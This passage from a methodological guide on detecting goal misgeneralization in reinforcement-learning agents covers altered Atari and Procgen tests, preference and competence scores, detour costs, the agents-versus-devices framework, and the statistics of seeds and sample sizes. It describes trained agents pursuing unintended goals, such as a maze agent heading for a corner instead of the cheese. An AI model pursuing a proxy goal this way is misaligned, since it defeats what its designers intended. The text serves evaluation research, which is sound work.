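| Breakout: paddle and ball made red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 1 → 1 |
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −21 → −21 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 70 → 0 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 219 → 2,063 |
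| Bank Heist: police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 13 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 244 → 202 |

The last two rows, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man, are the exceptions. The altered Bank Heist gave a larger reward for a robbery, but police cars constantly chased the player. For Ms. Pac-Man, Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired or had learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze. They still classify both changes as simplifications, although by their own standard the human scores don't support this.

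They also acknowledge that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, so the size of a drop is hard to interpret. An 80 per cent drop in one game is not necessarily a worse failure than a 40 per cent drop in another.

### Does a fall in score reveal a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents relied on shortcuts, meaning cues that happened to work in training. The human comparison is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it first appears.

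Every participant played the altered game last, after about half an hour with the original, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A second group that played the original throughout would show how much. Participants may also have known what to expect, since a sample instruction screen for Freeway told players that all the cars had stopped. The agents had no such warning.

Some edits changed how many points were available. Random play earned about nine times as much in the altered Asterix as in the original, so people's higher scores there are partly due to points being easier to earn. Removing the enemies from Seaquest also removed a source of points, so an agent that had learned to score by shooting them would score less even if it had never relied on a misleading cue.

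People and PPO also had very different scores on the original games. In Pong, people averaged −15 on the original, not far above random play, so they had little skill to lose. On the altered version they averaged −12, close to PPO's −15. The samples were also small, and in seven of the 13 games where people's averages rose, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two versions overlap. Because the same people played both versions, comparing each person's two scores would be more informative than comparing these intervals.

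An agent can also fail because it learned a rule that was sensible in the original game. In Freeway, waiting for a nearby car to pass is often right, but an agent that waits for a stopped car will wait forever. People can see that the car is not moving and change their plan, and the agent's failure to do so shows poor adaptation.

IMPALA kept nearly all of its score in the altered Pong and did slightly better in the altered Freeway, so both versions are playable without retraining. The other agents are therefore more likely to have failed because of what they had learned. To identify a particular shortcut, however, the tester needs to predict a particular mistake and see whether the agent makes it.

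A person's score on the altered game indicates whether someone who knows the original can adapt quickly, while training a fresh agent on it tests whether a network can learn the altered game at all. Using both would rule out more explanations than either one alone.

### Adjusting for differences that remain

Sometimes matching is impossible because the levels already exist or too few of them match. The tester can then record how the levels differ and adjust for it statistically. For the gem and the line, a simple model is

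$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+c\,(d_{\text{line}}-d_{\text{gem}}),$$

where the two *d*s are distances in steps. The estimate of *a* gives the preference when the objects are equally far away. This works only if the gem is nearer in some levels and the line in others. If the gem was always 8 steps nearer, the value at equal distance is a guess based on the shape of the curve.

Mini and colleagues used this kind of regression to study the mouse trained with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 area. They measured distances from the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse has to walk the same path to that square for either destination, so that path does not favour one over the other.

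After watching videos, Mini and colleagues suggested in their original forum post that three distances influenced the choice between the cheese and the corner: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. In the paper, they tested 11 measurements one at a time. Always guessing the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. Six measurements beat that baseline, and the best reached 77.5 per cent. The distance from the decision square to the corner did no better than the baseline, so the videos had been misleading about that distance.

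The six useful measurements overlapped heavily. Statisticians describe such overlap with the *variance inflation factor*,

$$\text{VIF}=\frac{1}{1-R^2},$$

where R² is the share of one measurement's variation that the others predict. Values above 4 are a common warning sign, and all six exceeded 5. For the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the factor was about 108, so the other five measurements predicted 99 per cent of its variation.

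With this much overlap, regression results can be misleading. Considered alone, a longer walk between the cheese and the corner was associated with fewer visits to the cheese. When Mini and colleagues put all six measurements into one model, the sign of this association reversed. They refitted the model on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three measurements whose signs never changed. In a forum post on this analysis, team members Peli and Alex report that another suspected factor was a statistical artefact.

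Even the three stable measurements were hard to separate. The walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese were correlated at 0.886. Leaving out the walking distance lowered the model's accuracy from 82.4 to 81.9 per cent, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowered it to 81.7 per cent. These drops amount to about five and seven of the 1,048 validation mazes.

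Mini and colleagues are confident that the walking distance to the cheese matters, partly because they also lengthened the walk in a matched pair of mazes. They are more cautious about the straight-line distance from the decision square. Across agents trained with cheese areas of different sizes, a longer walk predicted a lower chance of reaching the cheese for all 13 agents, while a longer straight-line distance did so for only nine.

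If straight-line distance affects the mouse's behaviour, the mouse is not simply maximising discounted reward, which depends only on the number of steps. A solver would then rate two cheese positions that differ only in straight-line distance as equally difficult, although the mouse treats them differently.

Adjustment should use only properties that the level has before the agent moves, because the number of steps the agent took and whether it died are results of its behaviour. For example, an agent with the wrong goal may run past the coin and die further on. Comparing only the episodes that agents survived would exclude some of the cases the tester wants to count.

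### When the number of objects changes

Some features, most clearly the number of objects, cannot change without affecting difficulty. Suppose each key is placed independently and is equally likely to be at any walking distance from 0 to 30 steps. The nearest of *n* keys is then 30/(*n* + 1) steps away on average, which is 15 steps for one key, 6 for four and about 3 for eight. Extra keys also make accidental contact more likely and can let the agent open more chests.

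The tester can hold the nearest key at a fixed distance and put the others further away, but collecting all of them then takes longer. Replacing the missing keys with harmless objects keeps the total number of objects constant, but introduces objects the agent has never seen. In both cases, the test measures the combined effect of adding keys and of whatever else had to change.

A separate test can estimate the effect of one of those other changes. Suppose an agent goes to a key before a chest in 95 per cent of levels with eight keys and 40 per cent of levels with one. The tester can place a single key either 3 or 15 steps away. If the agent goes to the key first in 45 per cent of the near levels and 38 per cent of the far ones, distance accounts for about 7 points of the 55-point difference, assuming distance has a similar effect when there are more keys.

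## Scoring what the agent pursued

Total reward falls in the same way whether an agent seeks something else or gets stuck, so a tester needs other scores.

### A record for each episode

It is better to record what happened in each episode and calculate scores afterwards. The table shows four invented episodes in one maze. The cheese is 12 steps from the start and the corner is 20, and the two routes split after 6 steps. The last two columns give the share of moves, from the split until the mouse reached the cheese or the corner, that brought it closer to each.

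| Episode | Reward | First reached | Ended by | Steps | Towards cheese | Towards corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | cheese | cheese | 12 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10 | corner | cheese | 40 | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0 | corner | time-out | 500 | 0% | 100% |
| D | 0 | neither | time-out | 500 | 50% | 50% |

In both B and C the mouse went straight to the corner, and in B it then went back for the cheese. Going by reward alone, though, B looks like A and C looks like D.

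The record should include places as well as objects, because an agent may reach the place it was heading for and stay there until time runs out. The paper *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. A tester who treated every time-out as a sign of lost competence would misclassify that episode.

Scoring deaths takes similar care. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on levels like those in training, and counted missed coins on levels with random coin positions. This keeps any extra danger in the random-coin levels out of the competence measure. But the two rates come from different levels, so they can't be added as shares of the same episodes.

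If the tester can read the agent's action probabilities, there is also a way to measure how strongly it favours a route without running the episode. Mini and colleagues take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the *n* moves along the route:

$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/n}.$$

Taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities makes long and short routes comparable, but it can hide a low probability on the one move that matters. If an agent makes 19 of the moves on a route with probability 0.99 and the turn at the split with probability 0.1, the mean is 0.88, although the agent would follow the whole route only 8 per cent of the time. The probability of the turn should therefore be reported separately.

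### Touching an object by accident

An agent may touch an object only because it lies on the way to something else. The *accidental contact rate* is how often this happens. To measure it, the tester leaves the object in the level without drawing it, so the agent can touch it but not see it.

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 5 by 5 mazes, an agent heading for a visible yellow line touched an invisible object first in about 20 per cent of episodes. An agent that always seeks the line will therefore reach it first only about 80 per cent of the time, so they treated 80 per cent as full preference.

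Suppose an agent reaches the line first in 75 per cent of episodes. Without the contact rate, it seems to go for the other object a quarter of the time. Let *q* be the share of episodes in which it seeks the line and *c* the accidental contact rate, assumed to be the same for both objects. If the agent always reaches one of them, then

$$\text{share for line}=q(1-c)+(1-q)c.$$

With *c* = 0.2, a share of 0.75 gives *q* = 0.55/0.6, or 92 per cent. The agent almost always seeks the line.

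In a test with a single object, the correction instead lowers the estimate of how often the agent seeks the object. Suppose an agent touches a visible coin in 75 per cent of levels and an invisible one in 70 per cent. If the agent seeks the coin in a share *q* of levels and always reaches it in those levels, then 0.75 = *q* + 0.70(1 − *q*), so *q* is about 17 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues found a real case of this kind. Their ordinary CoinRun agent, trained with the coin always at the right end, got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 levels with random coin positions, compared with 55.50 per cent for a policy that chose at random between moving right, right and up, and right and down. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

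An invisible coin gives a better baseline than a random policy, because the same agent plays with the same skill whether or not the coin is visible. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Even the agent they trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the visible coin less often than this estimate. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent's path somewhat, although the agent usually ran past it.

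Contact rates depend on the layout and on how the agent moves. The 20 per cent rate came from one agent in very small mazes, and another agent might take different routes between the same squares. The safest approach is to measure the rate for each agent on the levels used in the test.

### Plotting preference against competence

A preference score is hard to interpret without a measure of competence. In the small mazes, even an agent moving at random usually touched one of the objects before the 500-step limit, so nearly every episode produced an apparent choice. A 50 per cent share for each object could come from a skilled agent with no overall preference or from one moving at random.

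Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against its mean episode length, because separate averages over all the agents would not show how the two are related. If 20 of 100 agents have an unusual preference and 20 are slow, the tester needs to know whether they are the same 20.

Episode length is a fair measure of competence only if the objects are about equally far away. Otherwise, an agent that prefers the farther object will look less skilled. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring competence as the shortest distance to the object the agent reached, divided by the number of steps it took.

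### Episodes that reach neither object

Dropping the episodes in which an agent reaches neither object can reverse the result. Suppose a choice test puts a gem on one branch of a route and a line on the other, with a saw on the way to the line. An agent plays 100 levels:

| Agent turns towards | Reaches gem | Reaches line | Reaches neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gem | 38 | 0 | 2 | 40 |
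| line | 0 | 15 | 45 | 60 |

The agent turned towards the line in 60 of the 100 levels, but the saw usually killed it on the way. It reached the gem in 38 episodes, the line in 15 and neither in 47. If the tester drops the 47 unfinished episodes, the agent seems to prefer the gem, which it reached in 72 per cent of the remaining 53. Reporting all three outcomes shows that something went wrong but still puts the gem ahead, so the tester also needs the direction of the turn.

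If the record contains only outcomes, it should at least include "neither" as one of them. Brown and Young counted an episode this way when it reached 200 steps without the agent touching an object. When they fitted a score to each object, they included "no goal" as a third option and set its score to zero. An object's score then depends on how often the agent reaches it, as well as on how often the agent reaches it rather than the other object.

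Suppose one agent reaches the gem in 60 episodes, the line in 30 and neither in 10, while another has counts of 6, 3 and 91. Both reach the gem twice as often as the line. The log-odds of reaching the gem rather than neither are ln(60/10) = 1.8 for the first agent and ln(6/91) = −2.7 for the second. The low score could mean that the second agent has no interest in the gem or that it can't reach it, so a separate measure of competence is still needed.

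### Extra steps as evidence

An agent that goes out of its way for an object provides stronger evidence than one that touches it in passing. If *d* is the shortest distance between two places, the cost of a detour is

$$d(\text{start},\text{object})+d(\text{object},\text{destination})-d(\text{start},\text{destination}).$$

If the object is 5 steps from the start and 13 from the destination, and the direct route is 10 steps, the detour costs 8. The tester can place the object at several different costs and compare visible and invisible versions. These invented results show how often, in 100 levels, two agents touch a key they do not need:

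| Extra steps | Agent A, visible | Agent A, invisible | Agent B, visible | Agent B, invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 95 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 88 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 64 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 |

When the key is on the direct route, the agents look the same. When reaching it takes 4 extra steps, only Agent B goes to get it. The invisible version also rules out that Agent B was just wandering or following a wall past that square.

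Some detours are part of the best route to the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a mouse rewarded only for opening chests may do well to collect several keys first. Suppose it already has one key and can open two chests at steps 5 and 22, going back for a second key in between. If it picks up the second key on the way, it opens them at steps 7 and 12. With a discount factor of 0.999, the return is

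$$0.999^{6}+0.999^{11}=1.983 \quad\text{instead of}\quad 0.999^{4}+0.999^{21}=1.975.$$

The detour is therefore not evidence that the mouse wants keys for their own sake. The tester should count only the steps beyond the solver's best route, or use surplus keys that cannot open anything.

Detours can also show that an agent pursues more than one thing. If it detours to the gem or the line, whichever is nearer, both probably attract it. If it always went to the same object, its behavior would show that this object attracted it more, but not whether the other attracted it at all.

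### Goal-directed paths and fixed rules

A tester can also ask whether a whole path is easier to explain as that of an agent pursuing a goal or a "device" following a fixed rule. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) developed a way to calculate this in *Agents and Devices*, and Langosco and colleagues used it in their formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

Let τ be the path, *R* a possible goal and *d* a possible device. Each has a weight η, set before anyone sees the path. The probability of the path under each kind of explanation is

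$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues say that a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over its paths.

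This was tested on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. For each goal, the agent is assumed to make wrong moves at a fixed error rate, and the path's probability is averaged over all error rates from 0 to 1. If there are four possible moves and exactly one is best at each step, a 10-step path with no wrong moves has probability 1/11 under its goal. With two wrong moves, the probability falls to 1/4,455. A device chooses its next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it.

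The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | −log *p*, agent | −log *p*, device | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| shortest route to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| shortest route to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| random moves until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
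| shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation does not distinguish right goals from wrong ones. To tell them apart, the tester needs the reward or a comparison of how well each goal explains the path.

Orseau and colleagues tried more varied paths:

- They rated a 66-step route to a balloon as goal-directed, although 36 steps would have been enough. The balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the wasted steps.
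- A path that followed the walls came out as a device, because "turn when there is a wall in front" explained it well.
- A path that headed for one balloon and then switched to another was better explained as a device, unless the calculation allowed for changes of goal.

Langosco and colleagues did not allow for changes of goal. Their version allowed only single squares as goals, so it could misclassify an agent as a device when the agent skilfully fetches a key and then opens a chest.

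A high probability that a path came from a device doesn't mean that a simple rule explains the path well. Orseau and colleagues gave a path of 100 random moves a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, but both the device and agent explanations predicted the path worse than guessing each of the four moves at random. The path's negative log-probability was 141.6 as a device and 144.1 as an agent, compared with 138.6 (100 × ln 4) for guessing.

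Listing the possible goals and choosing sensible weights for them is hard in a large environment. A solver can find the best moves towards each of 400 squares, but CoinRun has no such solver. Langosco and colleagues mention training a new agent on each possible reward function and using its behaviour as the prediction, but say this is intractable in practice. It might be feasible for a short list, since ten candidate goals at 30 GPU-hours each would take 300 GPU-hours, but the result would then depend on which ten goals the tester had thought of.

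The choice of devices matters just as much. No table could list a response to every possible 64 by 64 image, so the tester would have to choose a smaller set of rules. If that set included "keep right and jump at obstacles", the rule might explain the CoinRun agent's path better than any goal, and so exclude the best-known example of goal misgeneralization from the formal definition.

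## How many agents and episodes a comparison needs

Suppose an agent takes a gem rather than a line in 700 of 1,000 levels. Its preference for the gem is 0.70, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 0.014. This result is precise for that agent but is weak evidence about the training method, because another agent trained the same way with a different seed might take the gem in only 300 levels.

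### One agent, a typical agent and a rare one

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to an individual rat in a maze, and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies of rat. Running one rat through the maze a thousand times gives a good picture of that rat, but describing the subspecies takes many rats. The amount of data a tester needs therefore depends on the question:

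- **What does this agent do?** More episodes give a better answer. With 100 episodes the standard error is at most 0.05, and with 1,000 it is at most 0.016.
- **What does this training method usually produce?** The number of agents matters most.
- **Does the method ever produce a certain rare behaviour?** The tester needs very many agents, but each can play fairly few episodes.

Most research on training seeds concerns the second question and measures scores rather than preferences. Agents with almost identical scores can have widely different preferences, as in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze. A tester should therefore measure the spread in preference directly, even if every agent did well in training.

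### Why extra episodes stop helping

Let *A* be the number of agents and *E* the number of episodes each one plays. The variance of the average preference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_W^2}{AE}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between agents' true preferences, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average variance between episodes of the same agent. If each episode ends in one of two choices and the mean preference is μ, then $\sigma_W^2=\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma_B^2$. With a mean of 0.7 and a between-agent standard deviation of 0.25, $\sigma_W^2$ is 0.21 − 0.0625 = 0.1475.

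| Agents | Episodes each | Total episodes | Between-agent part | Within-agent part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.01250 | 0.00003 | 0.112 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.00125 | 0.00003 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.00125 | 0.00030 | 0.039 |

With five agents, the standard error stays above 0.25/√5, or about 0.112, however many episodes each agent plays. Fifty agents playing 10 episodes each give a much better estimate than five agents playing 1,000 each, with a tenth as many episodes in total.

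Statisticians call data like these *nested*, because each episode belongs to an agent. A tester who treated the 5,000 episodes from five agents as independent would report a standard error of 0.0065, which is 17 times too small. Those 5,000 episodes provide about as much evidence about the training method as one episode from each of 17 agents.

If training one agent takes as much compute as running *k* test episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per agent is $\sqrt{k\,\sigma_W^2/\sigma_B^2}$. For *k* = 10,000, this is about 154. Beyond that number, it is more efficient to train another agent.

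The number of levels can also limit precision. If every agent plays the same $L$ levels, the peculiarities of those levels affect all the results and add $\sigma_L^2/L$ to the variance, where $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the levels' average results. This hardly matters with 1,000 levels, but with 20 hand-built levels and $\sigma_L = 0.2$, it contributes a standard error of 0.045, more than the whole error from 50 agents.

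Training can be nested too. Brown and Young's 96 two-stage agents came from 12 first-stage agents, each copied eight times. If one first-stage agent had an unusual preference because of its training seed, all eight copies could have inherited it, so the 96 agents are not 96 independent samples of first-stage training.

### When identical training looks different

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will show a striking difference by chance. The experiment therefore shows that seeds alone can produce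 such a result, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, estimated how often statistical tests give false positives. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test found a "significant" difference about 10 per cent of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, found one only slightly more than 5 per cent of the time.

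Researchers nevertheless usually train only 3 to 10 agents per task, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). This is mainly because training takes so much compute. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 GPU-days. In their tests of altered Atari games, Blüml and colleagues used three agents per algorithm, each playing 30 episodes. That is reasonable evidence for large drops in score that recur across many games, but poor evidence about any one algorithm on any one game.

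### Choosing the number of agents

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To compare two separately trained groups at the 5 per cent significance level with 80 per cent power, the number of agents per group is approximately

$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between agents. For preferences of 0.7 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, this gives 24.5, so the tester needs about 25 agents in each group. Detecting half that difference takes four times as many.

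*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement learning used for post-training, the further training of an already trained model. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 between seeds, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points requires 16 seeds per group, and detecting a gain of 2 points requires about 99.

The next table gives the power of Welch's t-test in simulations from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019). The paper expresses differences as multiples of the standard deviation, which the table converts to differences in preference using a standard deviation of 0.25.

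| Agents per group | Difference of 0.125 | Difference of 0.25 | Difference of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 98% |
| 50 | 69% | over 96% | over 98% |

Five agents per group are enough to detect only very large effects, and they make the effects that reach significance look too large. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the observed difference has to be about 0.36 to be significant. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant result will exaggerate it by at least 80 per cent.

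The calculation depends on an unknown standard deviation, which small pilot studies tend to underestimate, sometimes by a lot. If a pilot gives 0.15 when the true value is 0.25, the formula gives 9 agents per group instead of 25, and the actual power is only about 35 per cent. Colas and colleagues (2018) therefore recommend a pilot with at least 20 runs, followed by a main study somewhat larger than the formula calls for.

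The tester should also fix the number of agents before looking at the results. If the tester instead checks for significance after every fifth pair of agents and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the false-positive rate rises to about 19 per cent over ten checks.

Excluding agents that never learned the task can be reasonable, since they can't show which goal a competent agent pursues. But the tester should set the exclusion threshold beforehand, apply it to performance on training levels, and report how many agents it removed. Patterson and colleagues note that animal researchers sometimes drop rats that perform badly because they know of genes that cause poor performance, but nobody has comparable knowledge about training seeds.

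### Testing the same agents in both conditions

If the two conditions differ only in the test level, such as in the colour of an object, the tester does not need two groups of agents. Each agent can play both conditions, and the tester analyses the difference between its two preference scores. An agent's general preference for gems raises both scores, so most of it cancels out in the difference.

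Let *r* be the correlation across agents between their preferences in the two conditions. The variance of the differences is $\sigma_D^2=2\sigma^2(1-r)$, and the number of agents is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma_D^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The table applies this to a difference of 0.2. The tester has to estimate the spread from the data, so the table includes a small correction, which raises the size of each of the two separate groups from 25 to 26 agents.

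| Design | Correlation | Agents to train |
|---|---|---|
| separate groups | none | 52 |
| same agents in both conditions | 0 | 27 |
| same agents in both conditions | 0.5 | 15 |
| same agents in both conditions | 0.8 | 8 |

Testing each agent in both conditions roughly halves the number of agents needed, even if their scores in the two conditions are uncorrelated. Using the same levels and common random numbers in both conditions also reduces the variation within agents, which helps most when each agent plays only a few episodes.

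The gain is smaller when the edit affects agents differently. Suppose the average difference is 0.2 because one agent in five switches completely from the line to the gem and the others do not change. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the tester needs 34 agents.

Comparing two *training* methods is harder, because no agent can go through both. Patterson and colleagues suggest pairing runs by seed, so that the first agent from each method meets the same sequence of starting positions. This requires separate seeds for the agent and the environment, because creating a larger network takes more random draws, which would otherwise change the starting positions.

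The 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues instead treats runs of different algorithms as unpaired. Pairing is better if agents that share a seed develop similar preferences, but they may not, since small differences early in training can grow. The tester can calculate the correlation between paired agents' preferences, but should plan for unpaired groups unless a pilot shows that the correlation is substantial.

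### When the mean describes nobody

A mean preference of 0.7 could come from agents that each take the gem in about 70 per cent of levels, or from a group in which 70 per cent of agents always take it and the rest never do. In the second group, no agent behaves like the average, and retraining could produce an agent with either of two quite different goals.

There is good evidence that reinforcement-learning results are often not normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents got about −450 and a smaller group got about −250. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. About 68 per cent of the resulting distributions departed significantly from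 normal.

On one of those tasks, swinging up a pendulum, 30 per cent of the agents trained with proximal policy optimization failed. Their scores fell below the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. The same happens with the divided group of gem-seekers. Its standard deviation is 0.46, so the range runs from 0.24 to 1.16 and excludes every agent at 0.

The *interquartile mean*, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for summarising scores over many tasks, can hide even more, because it discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. If six of 20 agents score 0 and the other 14 score 1, the interquartile mean is 0.9. If only five score 0, it is 1.0, the same as if all 20 had scored 1. Patterson and colleagues warn against using it to remove bad runs when comparing algorithms on a single task. Their warning matters more for a safety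 test, where the minority may be the reason for testing.

The simplest remedy is to plot every agent as a dot. For a numerical summary, Tanaka and Mahmood recommend the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, though with few agents this is little more than the lowest and highest results. A *tolerance interval* accounts for the uncertainty that comes from having few agents. For example, 46 agents are enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the range from the lowest to the highest observed preference covers at least 90 per cent of all agents the method would produce, whatever the shape of the distribution.

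A comparison also needs more agents when each agent's preference is all-or-nothing. If one method produces gem-seekers in 70 per cent of runs and the other in 50 per cent, detecting the difference takes about 90 agents per group instead of 25.

### Bootstrapping and mixed-effects models

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. For a claim about a training method, it must draw whole agents:

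1. From *A* agents, draw *A* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the preferences of the agents drawn.
3. Repeat 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

If the tester draws individual episodes instead, the interval will be far too narrow, for the same reason that the standard error of 0.0065 was too small. When the same agents played both conditions, each agent's two results must stay together.

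Researchers disagree about when a bootstrap is safe. Patterson and colleagues use it by default. Agarwal and colleagues found that it works with as few as 10 runs, while the 2019 guide by Colas and colleagues advises against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50. Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Agarwal and colleagues combined runs from 26 games, so 10 runs per game gave them 260 scores. A tester with one preference per agent has only as many data points as agents, which is the situation Colas and colleagues studied.

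In the divided group, there is a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵) that five agents will all be gem-seekers. Every bootstrap sample then has an average of 1, and the interval has zero width. For small groups, Welch's t-test is a better choice than the bootstrap when the agents are separate, and an ordinary t-test on the differences is better when they are paired. Neither test can reveal a type of agent that the sample missed. Skewed results can raise the false-positive rate of Welch's test to about 10 per cent, so the 2019 guide suggests a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when in doubt.

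A *mixed-effects model* analyses every episode while keeping track of which agent and level it came from. For agent *i* on level *j*, with *x* equal to 0 in one condition and 1 in the other, a suitable model is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta_0+\beta_1x+u_i+v_ix+w_j.$$

The coefficient β₁ is the typical effect of the condition on the log-odds scale. The other terms allow for an agent's general preference ($u_i$), its own response to the condition ($v_i$), and the influence of the level ($w_j$). The term $v_i$ is easy to forget, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that every agent responds to the condition in the same way. Thousands of episodes from five agents would then count as strong evidence about all agents.

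If every agent plays the same levels in both conditions, a t-test on each agent's difference between conditions is a simpler way to answer the main question than a mixed-effects model. The model is useful when agents played different numbers of levels or when the tester has to adjust for distance. It usually assumes that the agents' deviations follow a normal distribution, and it pulls estimates for extreme agents towards the average, so it is poorly suited to finding an unusual agent or describing agents that fall into distinct groups.

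### Many conditions and many agents

At the 5 per cent level, a comparison with no real difference has a 1 in 20 chance of a false positive. With 16 such independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, so 16 comparisons lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003. To keep 80 per cent power for a difference of 0.2, each group needs about 45 agents instead of 25. Patterson and colleagues suggest asking fewer questions. A tester can name one or two main comparisons in advance, such as whether moving the coin changes where the agent goes, and treat the rest as ideas to test in a new experiment.

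Looking for unusual agents involves many more comparisons. The experiment with 512 agents trained on a white line produced 5,632 preferences. Even if no agent had any preference, testing each number against 50 per cent at the 5 per cent level would flag about 280 as significant. After a Bonferroni correction, a preference measured on 1,000 levels has to be below about 43 or above about 57 per cent to be significant. The strong preferences meet this threshold, but the apparent cycle of preferences in one agent does not, because they are all between 45 and 50 per cent.

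Brown and Young's fitted object scores also reduce the problem. Each score is based on all the pairs that contain the object, so a chance result in one pair has less influence.

### How many agents it takes to see a rare one

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of agents, the chance that at least one of *n* agents has it is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The number needed for a 95 per cent chance is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}.$$

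For a behaviour in 1 agent in 500, this gives 1,497 agents. Running 1,500 agents takes 1,000 GPU-hours at 40 GPU-minutes per agent, as in the simplified maze, and 36,000 GPU-hours at 24 GPU-hours per agent, as in ordinary Procgen.

Even a sample of 512 agents has only a 64 per cent chance of including such a case. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found exactly one highly competent agent that strongly preferred the white gem. One case among 512 agents is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90.

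A small study can also miss much more common behaviours. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that performed very badly in about 5 per cent of runs. A set of ten runs would contain no such failure about 60 per cent of the time. They found 30 runs sufficient to estimate the average in that example, but a new set of 30 would still have a 21 per cent chance of containing no failure.

When none of *n* agents shows the behaviour, the 95 per cent upper limit on its rate is roughly 3/*n*. If none of 100 agents shows it, the rate is probably below 3 per cent. With only 10 agents, the approximation is less accurate, giving 30 per cent when the exact limit is 26 per cent.

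A search for rare agents can start with fewer than 1,000 episodes from each agent. Suppose ordinary agents take a certain object 20 per cent of the time and rare ones take it 90 per cent of the time. If each agent plays 20 episodes and the tester flags any that takes the object at least 14 times, the tester will catch 99.8 per cent of the rare agents and should flag almost no ordinary ones. The flagged agents can then play 1,000 new levels. New levels are needed because the first results were used to select these agents and so tend to exaggerate their preference for the object.

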